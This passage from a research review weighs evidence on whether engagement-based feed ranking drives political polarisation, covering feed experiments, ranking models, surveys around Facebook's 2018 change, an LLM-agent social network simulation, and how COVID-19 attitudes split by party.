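| Gauthier and colleagues, on | 1,206 on X; seven weeks | Chronological feed to ranked | Opinions 0.12 standard deviations to the right; party feelings unchanged |
| Gauthier and colleagues, off | 3,759 on X; seven weeks | Ranked feed to chronological | None detected |
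| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer | 727 on X; one week | 91% fewer hostile posts | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more | 529 on X; one week | 23% more hostile posts | Other party 2.5 degrees colder |
| Jaidka and colleagues | 648 on X; four weeks | Politicians' posts hidden | None detected, but imprecise |
| Liu and colleagues | Nearly 9,000 on a copy of YouTube; short sessions | Slanted video recommendations | None detected |
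| Ludwig and colleagues | 3,092 in two countries; one sitting | Slanted news recommendations | Moderates' opinions more extreme; party feelings unchanged |

The longest experiments found no effect, while Piccardi and colleagues found one after a week, so the length of the experiments does not explain why their results differ. Length may still matter for effects that build up over years, which none of these experiments could measure.

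The type of change matters more. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and their effects can cancel out. Ludwig and colleagues suggest that this happened in Guess and colleagues' experiment, where they say the chronological feed increased hate speech. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that uncivil language decreased on Facebook, but the feed did contain more political content and more untrustworthy material, which could have offset the benefit of less incivility. Piccardi and colleagues, by contrast, changed only the hostile posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect.

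The platforms also differ in how much politics they show. Guess and colleagues reported that politics made up 13% or 14% of what people saw on Facebook in 2020. On X, it made up about a third of the posts that Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw, and half of the ranked feed that Gauthier and colleagues recorded. The researchers didn't all define politics in the same way, and Piccardi and colleagues had screened out people who saw little of it. But a change in how political posts are ranked can clearly affect more of the feed on X than on Facebook.

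Some attitudes are easier to change than others. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are too settled to change in seven weeks, whereas people may still be making up their minds about a new criminal investigation or a foreign war. Piccardi and colleagues show that feelings about parties can also change, at least briefly, when the change to the feed focuses on hostility.

Gauthier and colleagues may have found no change in those feelings because the effect was too small to detect. Milli and colleagues' audit implies that ranking added about a sixth of the hostile political tweets in Twitter's ranked feed in early 2023. Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of hostile posts and moved feelings by about 2 degrees. If the effect is proportional, removing only the sixth that ranking added would move them by about 0.4 degrees. The thermometer gap in Jaidka and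 colleagues' sample had a standard deviation of about 30 degrees, so 0.4 degrees is little more than 0.01 standard deviations. None of these experiments could reliably detect an effect that small. The estimate is very rough because Milli's and Piccardi's teams defined hostility differently, and Piccardi and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether the effect is proportional.

The difference between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off is the least certain part of the explanation, because it is based on one experiment with people who had chosen an unusual setting. A better test would randomly assign new users to a ranked or chronological feed before they followed anyone, track whom they followed and what they believed for several years, and then switch some of them to the other feed. A platform could do this with new accounts, but outside researchers would struggle to recruit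 people just as they join.

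## Do effects on individuals add up across a society?

Even an experiment that followed new users for years would leave most people's feeds unchanged. Gauthier and colleagues, for example, assigned feeds to about 5,000 people on X, far too few for a politician or a newspaper to notice.

Suppose a senator has a million followers. An attack on the other party gets 10,000 reshares, and an announcement about a new clinic gets 2,000. Researchers run an experiment that demotes attacks in the feeds of 5,000 followers. Even if all of them stop resharing attacks, the senator loses only about 50 reshares and carries on as before. If the platform demoted attacks for everyone, an attack might get 1,500 reshares, fewer than the clinic announcement. The senator's tone might then soften on television too, where people without an account would hear it. The experiment can't detect these wider effects, because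 its treated and control groups both hear from the same unchanged senator.

Participants' friends don't change either, because their own feeds still show them as many angry posts. For both reasons, an experiment on individuals may understate the effect of changing everyone's feed. It could also overstate that effect, because a senator who could no longer spread attacks on one platform might take them to another. A change that worked for 5,000 people would then have less effect across a country.

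### What ranking teaches publishers

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) calls ranking a "selection environment" for messages and argues that its effect on the supply of misinformation can do serious harm even if experiments on short-term persuasion give mixed results.

This paper is a commentary, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Comparing what the same publisher produces with and without ranking would be a better test than the complaints that BuzzFeed and European political parties made to Facebook.

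Newspapers allow such a comparison because they often give an article one headline in print and another online. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) matched the two versions at eleven major American newspapers from 2017 to 2024. Shen scored each headline's slant by whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. On average, online headlines were more negative than print ones. They also leaned further left, except at the Wall Street Journal, where they leaned further right.

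The difference in slant comes from a small minority of headlines. Among about 406,000 articles whose headline differed between print and online, the two versions had the same slant score in 90% of cases, and that score was nearly always zero. Shen's counts imply that the online version was more slanted in 6.6% of cases and the print version in 3.7%.

The scores are also crude. In Shen's example, a New York Times headline about a Republican plan read "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" online and "Dismantling the Care Act" in print. The online headline scores as strongly left-leaning and the print one as neutral, although many readers would find "dismantling" the more loaded word.

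Shen tested whether ranking caused the difference by using Facebook's announcement on 19 July 2022 that it had reduced political content in feeds. Over the next three weeks, the average post got about 27% fewer views, while reactions per view hardly changed. Editors seem to have responded. Before the announcement, each extra point of slant in a print headline went with an extra 0.71 points of difference between that headline and the Facebook post, compared with 0.41 afterwards. Shen found no such change around other randomly chosen dates.

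The results don't support Shen's conclusion that newspapers moderated their posts. An extra point of slant in a print headline went with an extra 0.34 points of slant on Facebook before the announcement and 0.62 points after it. Stories with slanted print headlines therefore became more slanted on Facebook compared with other stories. Editors were apparently changing their print headlines less for Facebook, whichever direction those changes had moved the slant. This is good evidence that newsrooms adapt to ranking within weeks, but weak evidence that ranking had made their headlines more partisan.

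Shen also estimates that changes to the algorithm could eliminate about 90% of the extra slant online, using a mathematical model of readers, Facebook and editors fitted to counts of views, comments and shares. In the model, Facebook favours slanted posts more than their likely engagement would explain, and the 90% comes from removing that extra preference. Removing only the weight on engagement eliminates 16%. Facebook is not known to have had a separate preference for slant, so the extra preference in the model may reflect some other quality that helped those posts. The 90% is therefore a poor guide to the effect of engagement-based ranking.

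### How other people's reactions change a feed

Ranking can also affect a whole society when publishers don't adapt, because each person's feed depends on how everyone else reacts. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a model with a fixed supply of news.

People in the model want to know a fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Their initial beliefs form a bell curve around the truth, and news articles are spread in a similar way. One after another, people look at a ranked list and click on one article. They are more likely to choose an article near the top, and most prefer articles from their own side. They can see which side an article is on before they open it, but not how extreme it is.

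After reading, a person may "highlight" the article, which stands for liking or sharing it. People do this only if the article is close to what they already believe, and people with extreme beliefs do it more readily. In the simplest version, the chance that someone is willing to highlight anything is

$$p = 1 - e^{-z^2/2}$$

where *z* is how many standard deviations the person's belief lies from the centre. The chance is zero for someone exactly in the centre, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

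The platform then ranks articles by popularity. A click adds 1 point, and a highlight adds a further η points, where η is a weight the platform chooses. If *n* people click on an article and a share *h* of them highlight it, its popularity rises by

$$n(1 + \eta h)$$

Suppose 100 people open each of two articles, and 5 highlight the moderate one while 20 highlight the extreme one. These numbers are invented.

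| Weight on a highlight (η) | Moderate article | Extreme article |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 125 | 200 |
| 30 | 250 | 700 |

If the weight is above zero, the extreme article moves up the list. The next reader, even a moderate, is then more likely to click on it, and some of the new readers highlight it in turn. When Germano and colleagues raised the weight (η) from 0 to 100 in a simulation, the average distance between what the left and the right clicked on grew from 1.8 to 2.8 on the model's scale, and the average distance between the clicked articles and the truth grew from 2.4 to 3.6.

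Engagement rises too, because the people most willing to share come across content they agree with more often. A platform that wants engagement will therefore choose a high weight, even if it has no interest in politics. But everyone in the model has to click on something. On a real platform, moderates who dislike what they see can leave, which would limit how much engagement the platform gains from a high weight.

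The result depends on people with extreme views sharing more than others. If everyone were equally willing to share, giving shares more weight would favour articles near the truth, because most people's beliefs are near it, and both polarisation and misinformation would fall. Germano and colleagues cite data on more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which people with extreme politics shared a large part of the political news but not of the sport or entertainment. They suggest that rewarding shares may have helped accurate health information to spread early in the pandemic, when people were sharing local infection rates and their experiences of symptoms. If so, giving shares the same weight could be useful for a health question until the political parties take sides on it.

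Personalisation also increases engagement and polarisation, even if extreme people are no more willing to share than anyone else. The platform keeps separate lists for the left and the right, and a click from the other side counts for only 1 − λ of a click from one's own. As λ rises from 0, where everyone sees the same list, to 1, where each side's list ignores the other side's clicks, people see, click on and highlight more from their own side, so engagement and polarisation both rise. Misinformation hardly changes, because people mostly replace the other side's articles with equally inaccurate ones from their own.

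In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, including Germano and Gómez, tested the process on real people. They built a small news site where participants' clicks, and in one version their highlights, changed the ranking that later participants saw. The other version ignored highlights and did not personalise the ranking. The version that counted highlights gave them heavy weight and personalised the ranking by political side, and its participants clicked on more extreme articles and divided more sharply by side. The experiment changed both features together, so only the team's simulations can separate their effects.

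In both the model and the experiment, "polarisation" means a difference in what people click on, and neither measures attitudes. The Facebook experiments of 2020 showed that large changes in what people see can leave their attitudes unchanged.

### Surveys before and after Facebook's 2018 change

Germano and colleagues therefore looked for a shift in attitudes after January 2018, when Facebook changed its ranking for all its users at once. They compared people likely to be affected with people less likely to be affected, before and after the change.

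| | Italy | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2017 to June 2018 | January 2016 to July 2019 |
| Survey responses | 26,558 | 11,234 |
| People likely to be affected | Those who used the internet to form political opinions | Facebook users |
| Comparison group | Those who did not | Users of other social media |
| Share with non-moderate views before the change | 36% | 19% |
| Extra increase among those likely to be affected | 4.6 percentage points | 7.2 percentage points |

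In Italy, "non-moderate" covered anyone who chose "left" or "right" rather than the centre, centre-left or centre-right. In the United States, it meant "very liberal" or "very conservative". Only the Italian surveys also measured affective polarisation, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations more among people who used the internet for politics. (The paper's text says 0.9, but the figures in its table imply 0.12.)

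That is about four times the largest effect compatible with the Facebook experiments of 2020. Germano and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because changing the ranking for everyone has a larger effect than changing it for a few people, and because attitudes take time to change. In Italy, the increase in non-moderate views became statistically clear only in the third month after the ranking changed. This explanation is plausible, but the surveys have several weaknesses.

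The Italian survey didn't ask about Facebook, so the researchers relied on internet use instead. Italy also held a general election in March 2018. Leaving out January to March made the estimates larger, if anything, but it can't remove the effects of the election result. The Five Star Movement, a party that had built its following online, won the most votes, which could have affected internet users in particular.

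The American surveys did include questions about Facebook, but only six surveys were done, at irregular intervals over three and a half years. Facebook users were about 5 percentage points less likely than similar users of other social media to hold non-moderate views before the change, and about 2 points more likely afterwards. Some of this shift could be due to changes in who used Facebook. If moderates left, the remaining users would be more extreme on average even if nobody had changed their mind.

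Facebook also changed several things at once. It gave less weight to interactions between people who weren't friends, which Germano and colleagues count as more personalisation. The surveys can't show whether this change or the weight on reshares had the larger effect.

Comparing users with non-users also subtracts any effect that reached both. If Facebook's change made Italian politicians harsher, people who never went online would have heard them too. In the simplest version of the analysis, affective polarisation rose by 0.126 points on the survey's index among people who did not use the internet for politics, and by a further 0.049 among those who did. The larger increase, which both groups shared, could be a supply effect or a result of the election. The survey data can't separate the two, and the shared increase matters most for the claim about society as a whole.

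### A simulated network that divided anyway

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, doubt that ranking is the underlying cause of the problem. They simulated a social network of 500 users, each played by a language model. Each user's profile, which included age, religion, party and interests, was based on a real respondent to an American election survey. The users could post about news headlines, repost and follow each other.

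The network soon split by party. On average, about 92% of follows were between users of the same party. The most-followed tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers, and more partisan users attracted slightly more followers and reposts. Larooij and Törnberg argue that reposting and following reinforce each other, because people repost what provokes a reaction, those reposts influence whom others follow, and those follows determine what everyone sees next.

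They describe this as happening without a complex recommendation algorithm, but half of each ten-post feed in their basic network consisted of widely reposted posts from accounts the user didn't follow, which is a simple form of engagement-based ranking. Their chronological version is the fairer test because it showed the newest posts from such accounts instead. In that version, attention was much more equal, and the most popular account had 56 followers on average instead of 203. But users still followed their own party just as much, and the link between partisanship and popularity was stronger.

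They also tried five other changes, such as hiding follower counts and showing more posts from the other party. Promoting empathetic and well-reasoned posts reduced the separation most, but about 87% of follows were still within a party.

The simulation shows that users can separate by party without engagement-based ranking. But it measured whom users followed, not how they felt about opponents, and real users can follow only their own party without being hostile to the other, so it doesn't show that hostility can also arise without such ranking.

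The simulated users are another weakness. A language model told to act as a Republican may follow other Republicans because its training text portrays Republicans that way. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns from two other language models, but those probably learned the same stereotypes from similar text. They treat their results as upper limits on what such changes could achieve, because they made each change stronger than a company would. But the results are upper limits only if simulated users respond to the changes at least as much as real users would.

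The chronological feed did better in both Chavalarias and colleagues' simulation and Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter. Neither study measured exactly what Larooij and Törnberg did, but the difference in results is a reason not to rely on any one simulation.

Simulations can sometimes predict what real users do. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), by a team that includes researchers at Meta, tested ways to increase engagement with verified news on 13,835 simulated users. When the team added news to the feeds, the results were in the same direction as those of a comparable experiment on people, and the effect was similar in size after adjusting for the amount of news added. This is encouraging for simulating small changes to a feed, but it is little evidence that simulated users can reproduce how people follow others, argue and change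 their minds over years.

### What 1.5 degrees could mean for a country

The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested in 2024 narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees, against an American trend of about 0.6 degrees a year. Applying that figure to the whole country assumes that every adult would respond as the participants did, that the effect would last and that nobody else would adapt. A simple formula shows how much these assumptions matter:

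$$\text{national change} = u \times k \times 1.5 + s$$

Here *u* is the share of adults who use such feeds as the participants did, *k* is the share of the effect that lasts, and *s* is the change that reaches everyone because politicians, publishers and friends behave differently. The values of *u*, *k* and *s* below are invented.

| Assumptions | Narrowing of the gap | Equivalent in years of the trend |
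|---|---|---|
| All adults respond, the effect lasts, nobody else adapts | 1.5 degrees | 2.5 |
| Half of adults respond | 0.75 degrees | 1.25 |
| Half of adults respond and half of the effect fades | 0.4 degrees | 0.6 |
| Half of adults respond, the effect lasts, and calmer politicians and media narrow everyone's gap by another 1.5 degrees | 2.25 degrees | 3.75 |

The total could be smaller still if people moved to angrier platforms, which would make *s* negative. The gap widened by 29 degrees between 1978 and 2020, and even the largest figure in the table is only about 8% of that.

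The Italian surveys suggest a larger effect, of 0.12 standard deviations. The gap on the American thermometer has a standard deviation of about 30 degrees, so an effect of that size would be about 3.6 degrees, or six years of the trend. This conversion is very loose because the Italian index measures feelings differently, and the estimate itself may partly reflect the election.

Effects could also build up over time, but not by 1.5 degrees a year. At that rate, ranking would have added 15 degrees in a decade when the trend added about 6, so all other influences combined would have had to bring the parties about 9 degrees closer. Ranking could still be adding 0.1 degrees a year, which would account for about a sixth of the trend and be too small for any experiment lasting a few months to detect.

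All of these figures are about what a platform could achieve by changing its ranking now. This effect may be larger or smaller than what its ranking contributed in the past, since a new formula could also reduce hostility that ranking never caused.

### Changing the feed for a whole region

To measure the missing effects, a platform would have to change the ranking for everyone in some randomly chosen places. Suppose it divided its market into 200 regions and, in 100 of them, ranked hostile posts lower for two years. Researchers would track what local politicians and newspapers published in all 200 regions, and survey both users and non-users of the platform. If non-users became less hostile in the treated regions than in the other regions, the cause would have to be the politicians, newspapers and people around them, because non-users don't see the feed.

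The platform could also change the ranking for only half the users in some regions. If the other half became less hostile than users in regions with no change, the difference would show how much the effect spreads from person to person.

Such an experiment needs many regions, however many people live in each. Suppose the normal change in the thermometer gap varies across regions with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. With 100 regions in each group, researchers could reliably detect an effect as small as about 1.2 degrees. With only ten in each group, the effect would have to be about 4 degrees, which is larger than any estimate so far.

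National politicians are harder to study this way, because they address every region at once and would have little reason to change their tone for half of them. Randomising whole countries would solve this, but there are few countries and they differ greatly. A platform that plans to change its ranking everywhere could at least introduce the new ranking country by country, in random order, over a year or two. If Facebook had done this in 2018, researchers could better estimate how much of the change in Italy was due to an election.

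A cheaper experiment could test the supply effect alone. The platform would randomly choose half of all politicians and publishers, reduce the reach of their attacks among all users for several months, and compare what the two halves then posted. This would show whether politicians and publishers write fewer attacks when attacks spread less, but not whether voters' feelings change as a result. Outside researchers can't run either experiment without the platform's cooperation, because a browser extension changes only the feeds of people who install it.

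## How COVID-19 became a partisan issue, and what part feeds played

COVID-19 is useful for studying how a health question becomes partisan, because Americans had no opinions about the virus when it appeared. By the summer of 2021, Democrats and Republicans were more than 40 percentage points apart on whether they wore masks. Over that period, people heard about the virus from party leaders, news organisations and ranked feeds, so it is hard to measure how much each contributed to the split.

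### How the gap opened

*Political Polarization During Disease Outbreaks* (McMurtry and Cheu, 2026) analysed 170 American opinion polls from 13 outbreaks over nearly 70 years. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *COVID-19 Revealed Record-High Political Divides in Public Health* (2025), Democrats were about 5 points more likely than Republicans to be very worried about infection in earlier outbreaks, and nearly 25 points more likely during COVID-19. The gap in vaccine hesitancy rose from under 2 points to nearly 24.

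After adjusting for differences between surveys, McMurtry and Cheu estimated that COVID-19 added about 20 points to the partisan gap in worry (plausible range 12 to 28) and 26 points to the partisan gap in vaccine hesitancy (7 to 45). The vaccine estimate is imprecise, probably because 71% of the vaccine polls were about COVID-19, which left few earlier polls for comparison.

In WashU Brown School's *Polarization around vaccine hesitancy was 12 times greater than past outbreaks*, McMurtry describes a sudden jump in polarization that the parties' gradual separation can't explain. The gradual spread of social media can't explain it alone either, because Facebook already ranked its feed during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, yet the parties differed only slightly over the outbreaks before COVID-19. Unlike those outbreaks, COVID-19 closed schools and businesses across the country, so party leaders had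 far more to disagree about. Feed ranking could have widened the gap that their disagreement opened.

*When can individual partisanship be tempered?* (Canes-Wrone, Rothwell and Makridis, 2026) tracks the partisan gap during the pandemic using 164,327 survey responses that Gallup collected from 54,216 adults between March 2020 and September 2021. It cites earlier research which found that Democrats and Republicans took up masks, isolation and home working at similar rates in March and April 2020. The two groups then diverged. The table adds two later polls, by Pew Research Center and the health research organisation KFF.

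| Date | Measure | Gap between Democrats and Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to February 2021 | Wore a mask outside the home in the past week | 14 to 29 points |
| Summer 2021 | The same | 42 to 50 points |
| February 2021 | Mostly or completely isolated from other households | Over 30 points |
| Summer 2021 | The same | Less than half the February figure |
| November 2024 | Had the updated COVID-19 vaccine or probably would | 42 points |
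| January 2026 | Confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children | 51 points |

The rows report answers to different questions, so they don't form a single trend. The partisan gap also appeared among older people, the group most at risk. In the 2024 poll, 84% of Democrats aged 65 and over had received the updated vaccine or expected to, compared with about 30% of Republicans of that age, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't plan to get another COVID shot* (2024).

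Once vaccines became widely available in spring 2021, the gap in isolation shrank because many Democrats stopped isolating, while the gap in mask-wearing grew. Canes-Wrone and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much effort each behaviour takes and how visible it is. Isolation is hard to keep up and largely invisible, so people abandon it when the danger falls. Wearing a mask takes little effort and is easy for others to see, so people can wear or refuse one to show which side they are on.

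### Where the gap stands in 2026

The partisan gap remains widest for COVID-19 vaccines, but it now extends to some others. In January 2026, KFF (2026) found that 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children. The figures were 85% and 61% for the hepatitis B vaccine, and about 80% and 52% for the flu vaccine. But at least eight in ten people in each party were confident in the polio vaccine and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine.

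The vaccines with wide partisan gaps are the ones the Trump administration had recently stopped recommending for every child. It still recommended the MMR and polio vaccines. Its supporters may have been following the new advice, though the divide over COVID-19 vaccines was already years old.

KFF's October poll found that confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines was still high in both parties. President Trump had recently issued an executive order calling for changes that included splitting the MMR vaccine into three. Gallup's *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) reported that over seven in ten Americans supported childhood vaccination in November, though support was lower than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans. In a YouGov poll that month, 30% of Republicans thought children get too many vaccines (*30% of Republicans say American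 children get too many vaccines*, 2026).

The parties' supporters also differ in whether they vaccinate. *Partisan differences in childhood measles vaccination and general refusals* (2026) cites a survey that found a gap of about 5.5 percentage points in MMR vaccination. That is much smaller than the gaps over COVID-19, but measles spreads so easily that about 95% of people need immunity to prevent outbreaks.

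### Did supporters follow their leaders?

Trump publicly played down the virus in the spring of 2020, while Democratic leaders emphasised the danger. If people followed their party leaders, Trump's supporters should have moved furthest from Democrats.

*Politicization of a Pathogen* (Relihan, Holman and colleagues, 2023) draws on a survey of 6,514 people in March and April 2020 and a follow-up with 5,661 of them that autumn. It found that fear of COVID-19, the perceived risk of dying from it and protective behaviour all divided more sharply by party over those six months. Republicans who supported Trump responded less strongly to the virus than other Republicans at the start, and the difference grew.

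Two features of the survey make this more convincing. The researchers knew each person's party from before the pandemic, so people's views of the virus couldn't have influenced which party they gave. They also asked how likely people thought they were to catch seasonal flu, and neither party nor support for Trump predicted the answers, so Trump's supporters weren't simply less worried about illness. But his supporters may also have watched different television and seen different posts than other Republicans did. The survey can't separate the effect of what Trump said from that of the media that carried and repeated it.

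Trump later gave the opposite cue. On 11 July 2020, he unexpectedly wore a mask at Walter Reed, a military hospital, and on 20 July he endorsed masks. Economists who studied the episode found that social media users then engaged more with mask-related topics and wrote about them more positively. This shows that a leader can change online discussion, but it isn't evidence that more Republicans wore masks. In Gallup's surveys, the partisan gap in mask-wearing never fell below 14 percentage points.

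When Joe Biden became president in January 2021, the same vaccines had a new chief advocate. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Politics in Public Health*, compared surveys from just before and after the inauguration. The share of people refusing the vaccine fell by over eight percentage points in California, which had voted for Biden, and by about three in Texas, which had voted for Trump.

The team also tracked daily vaccinations of people aged 65 and over in 2,711 counties. The daily rate fell by about 0.9% relative to other counties for each extra percentage point of Trump's lead over Biden in the 2020 vote. This estimate implies that the rate in a county that Trump won by 30 points fell by about 40% relative to a county that Biden won by 30.

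The relationship between votes and vaccinations was stable before Biden's inauguration and changed within days of it. That timing fits a party cue better than a gradual shortage of willing people, which could have slowed vaccination sooner in counties that voted for Trump because fewer people there were eager to get vaccinated. The new administration also changed vaccine policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Biden's endorsement.

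Other evidence on cues is mixed. Canes-Wrone and colleagues cite research by Gadarian and colleagues in which endorsements by party leaders did not significantly change people's views of COVID-19 policies, possibly because people already knew where their leaders stood. Another study they cite found that both Republican and Democratic counties reduced travel when governors recommended staying at home. Democratic counties responded more strongly, particularly when the governor was a Republican.

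People also responded to what leaders of either party did. Canes-Wrone and colleagues found that Americans were more likely to approve of their state's response if they shared the governor's party. The gap narrowed substantially when a Republican governor imposed restrictions or a Democratic governor avoided them, because the other party's supporters became more approving. This result suggests that the size of the divide depended partly on politicians' choices, although approval of a state's response isn't the same as a belief about the virus.

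More recently, trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, has changed with the party in power. In September 2023, under Biden, 88% of Democrats trusted it for information about vaccines. By January 2026, under Trump, that share had fallen to 55%, compared with 43% of Republicans, according to KFF. Democrats may have been reacting to the president's party, but the agency's advice had also changed. Among Democrats who had heard about the new childhood vaccine schedule, 83% thought it would harm children's health.

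### What newspapers and television added

Most people hear party leaders through the news, so journalists' choices could also have made the virus seem like a partisan issue. In *Politicization and Polarization in COVID-19 News Coverage*, Hart, Chinn and Soroka (2020) counted mentions of politicians and scientists in 6,985 stories from March to May 2020. In newspapers, mentions of politicians rose sharply between 6 and 13 March, and politicians then appeared more often than scientists. On television (ABC, CBS and NBC), scientists appeared about as often as politicians or more often, depending on the word list used to count them. From the start, the language around Republicans also differed from that around Democrats.

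*Politicizing the Pandemic?* (2025) seems to contradict this. It analysed front-page articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and a random sample of local newspapers between 21 February and 15 May 2020. Only about one article in ten framed the pandemic as a conflict between parties or a political game.

Both findings can be right because they depend on different measures. Hart and colleagues' method counts an article about a governor closing schools towards politicisation because it mentions a politician, but the article has partisan framing only if the journalist presents the closure as a fight between parties. Their list of Republican words also included "administration" and "White House", which are hard to avoid when reporting on a national emergency. Their count shows how prominent politicians were, while the analysis of framing better indicates how often newspapers told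 the story as party conflict. However, readers can still take a party cue from a plain report of a leader's position.

The two national newspapers used partisan framing far more often than the local ones. The closure of local newspapers may therefore have exposed people to more of it. A feed could have the same effect if it replaced local stories with national ones, but neither analysis examined what feeds showed people.

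Coverage also varied with an outlet's politics. *A Role for News Media in Mass Polarization during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) analysed more than half a million items from the websites and Twitter accounts of 31 American news outlets over three years. Conservative outlets relied heavily on politicised language and references to the opposing party. Conservative audiences on Twitter also became more likely to engage with and retweet COVID-19 news, and these sharing patterns predicted vaccination and death rates across counties. The county-level correlation doesn't establish what changed anyone's mind, and users were retweeting from feeds that Twitter had already ranked.

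Fox News and other conservative outlets played down the threat of the virus, according to research cited by Relihan and colleagues. Hart and colleagues cite a finding that people who used conservative media more often were more likely to be misinformed about the virus. This is consistent with the view that television deepened the divide, but people who already doubted the danger may have chosen presenters who agreed with them.

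*Depolarized by the Media?* surveyed 1,262 Trump and Biden voters in May and June 2021. The two groups disagreed more about measures such as masks when they used mostly liberal or mostly conservative news. This link was stronger for television and newspapers than for online news, explaining an extra 3.7% of the variation in people's views compared with 1.5%.

That comparison reveals little about feeds, because "online" meant websites such as those of CNN and Fox News. The measure of one-sidedness is also flawed. The researchers subtracted each person's use of conservative news from their use of liberal news, so someone who followed neither scored the same as someone who followed both equally. Some people who seemed to follow a mix of news may have followed hardly any, and held weaker opinions for that reason.

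### False claims, misleading stories and party conflict

Research on health information in feeds often combines three kinds of content:

- **False health claims**, such as a post claiming that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips.
- **True but misleading stories**, such as an accurate report of a death soon after vaccination under a headline that implies the vaccine caused it.
- **Health stories told as party conflict**, such as an accurate report of one party's leaders attacking the other's over masks. Such a story need not contain any medical claim.

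A fact-checker can flag a false claim but has little to correct in an accurate story with an alarming headline. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, tested which of these two kinds did more to discourage vaccination. They reasoned that the total effect depends on both how persuasive an item is and how many people see it:

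$$\text{total effect} = \sum_i v_i \times d_i$$

Here *v* is the number of people who saw link *i*, and *d* is how much seeing it changes the average person's intention to get vaccinated. In an invented example, a false story that lowers intentions by 2 percentage points among a million viewers puts off 20,000 people. A misleading headline that lowers them by half a point among 50 million viewers puts off 250,000.

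To estimate *d*, the researchers showed participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. They used those answers, further ratings by volunteers and a language-processing model to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of the vaccine rollout. They took the number of viewers from Facebook's data.

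MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that the links received 2.7 billion views, of which stories flagged by fact-checkers as misinformation received only 0.3%. Flagged stories were more persuasive per view, but unflagged vaccine-sceptical stories reduced vaccination intentions 46 times as much in total. The most viewed link was a mainstream news story about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. Its headline suggested that the vaccine was responsible, although the article stated that the cause of death was uncertain. The story received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together.

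These results are strong evidence that false claims were a small part of the vaccine-sceptical material on Facebook. They are much weaker evidence about the partisan gap. Participants rated how politically slanted each headline seemed, but only the suggestion that the vaccine harms health reliably predicted a headline's effect, and people of either party could react to that suggestion.

The researchers also estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated if Facebook users hadn't seen the vaccine-sceptical links. We can use this figure to set a rough upper limit on how much the links added to the partisan gap. About 70 million American adults called themselves Republicans in 2021. If all 3 million people had been Republicans, the links would account for about 4 points of difference between the parties. The gap in vaccine hesitancy was nearly 24 points.

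The links probably contributed less than this, since some of the 3 million must have been Democrats or independents. The calculation also attributes the whole effect to Facebook, although people would have seen some of the links in a chronological feed. But it omits posts without links, other platforms and everything after the first three months. It also relies on intentions that people reported straight after reading a headline, and they may have acted differently.

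Experiments on false claims generally find small effects. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes a randomised trial in Britain and the United States. Reading five posts with false claims about COVID-19 vaccines slightly reduced the number of people who said they would "definitely" get vaccinated.

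Surveys show a stronger link, but they can't establish its cause. In May 2026, KFF (2026) found that 37% of people who used social media for health information at least weekly thought it was probably or definitely true that the MMR vaccine had been proven to cause autism, compared with 16% of people who never used it for that purpose. The link remained after KFF adjusted for age, education, party and other characteristics. Feeds may have misled some of these people, but people who distrust doctors may also be more likely to look for health advice online. Because the link remains among people of the same party, it is mainly evidence about false beliefs and doesn't explain why the parties differ.

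### Did ranking widen the gap?

In *The Role of Bias in News Recommendation*, Kolb, Nalis and colleagues (2022) came closest to measuring what a recommender added to pandemic news. They trained their own recommender on clicks by readers of *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper, using one week from before the pandemic and one from each of its first three waves in Austria.

They then measured how similar the model's top ten articles for each reader were to one another. For each pair of articles, they divided the number of shared keywords by the number that appeared in either article. Two articles with five keywords each, one of them shared, would score one-ninth, or 0.11.

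| Period | Average similarity | Reader's next article was in the model's top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 0.006 | 28% |
| First wave | 0.080 | 37% |
| Second wave | 0.017 | 38% |
| Third wave | 0.014 | 38% |

Kolb and colleagues interpret the greater similarity as a filter bubble, but a simpler explanation is that the newspaper was full of articles about the virus and readers were clicking on them. They report that nearly all clicks in the first-wave week were on such articles. Any selection of articles would then have looked more alike, even a list of the newest ones, which the team didn't test. Articles on the same topic can also express different opinions. For example, a health ministry's advice and an opposition leader's attack on it could both have the keyword "coronavirus". The team also didn't measure what readers believed.

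Audits of YouTube's health recommendations usually classify videos by whether the medical claims are true, so they measure exposure to false claims but not to partisan messages. An audit could find that YouTube steers people towards accurate videos about COVID-19 without recording that one of them shows a senator blaming the other party for deaths.

The table shows what each study of health information measured.

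| Study | Content measured | Tested ranking? | Measured the party gap in health views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | False claims and true but misleading stories | No | No |
| Altay and colleagues | Outlets rated untrustworthy | No | No |
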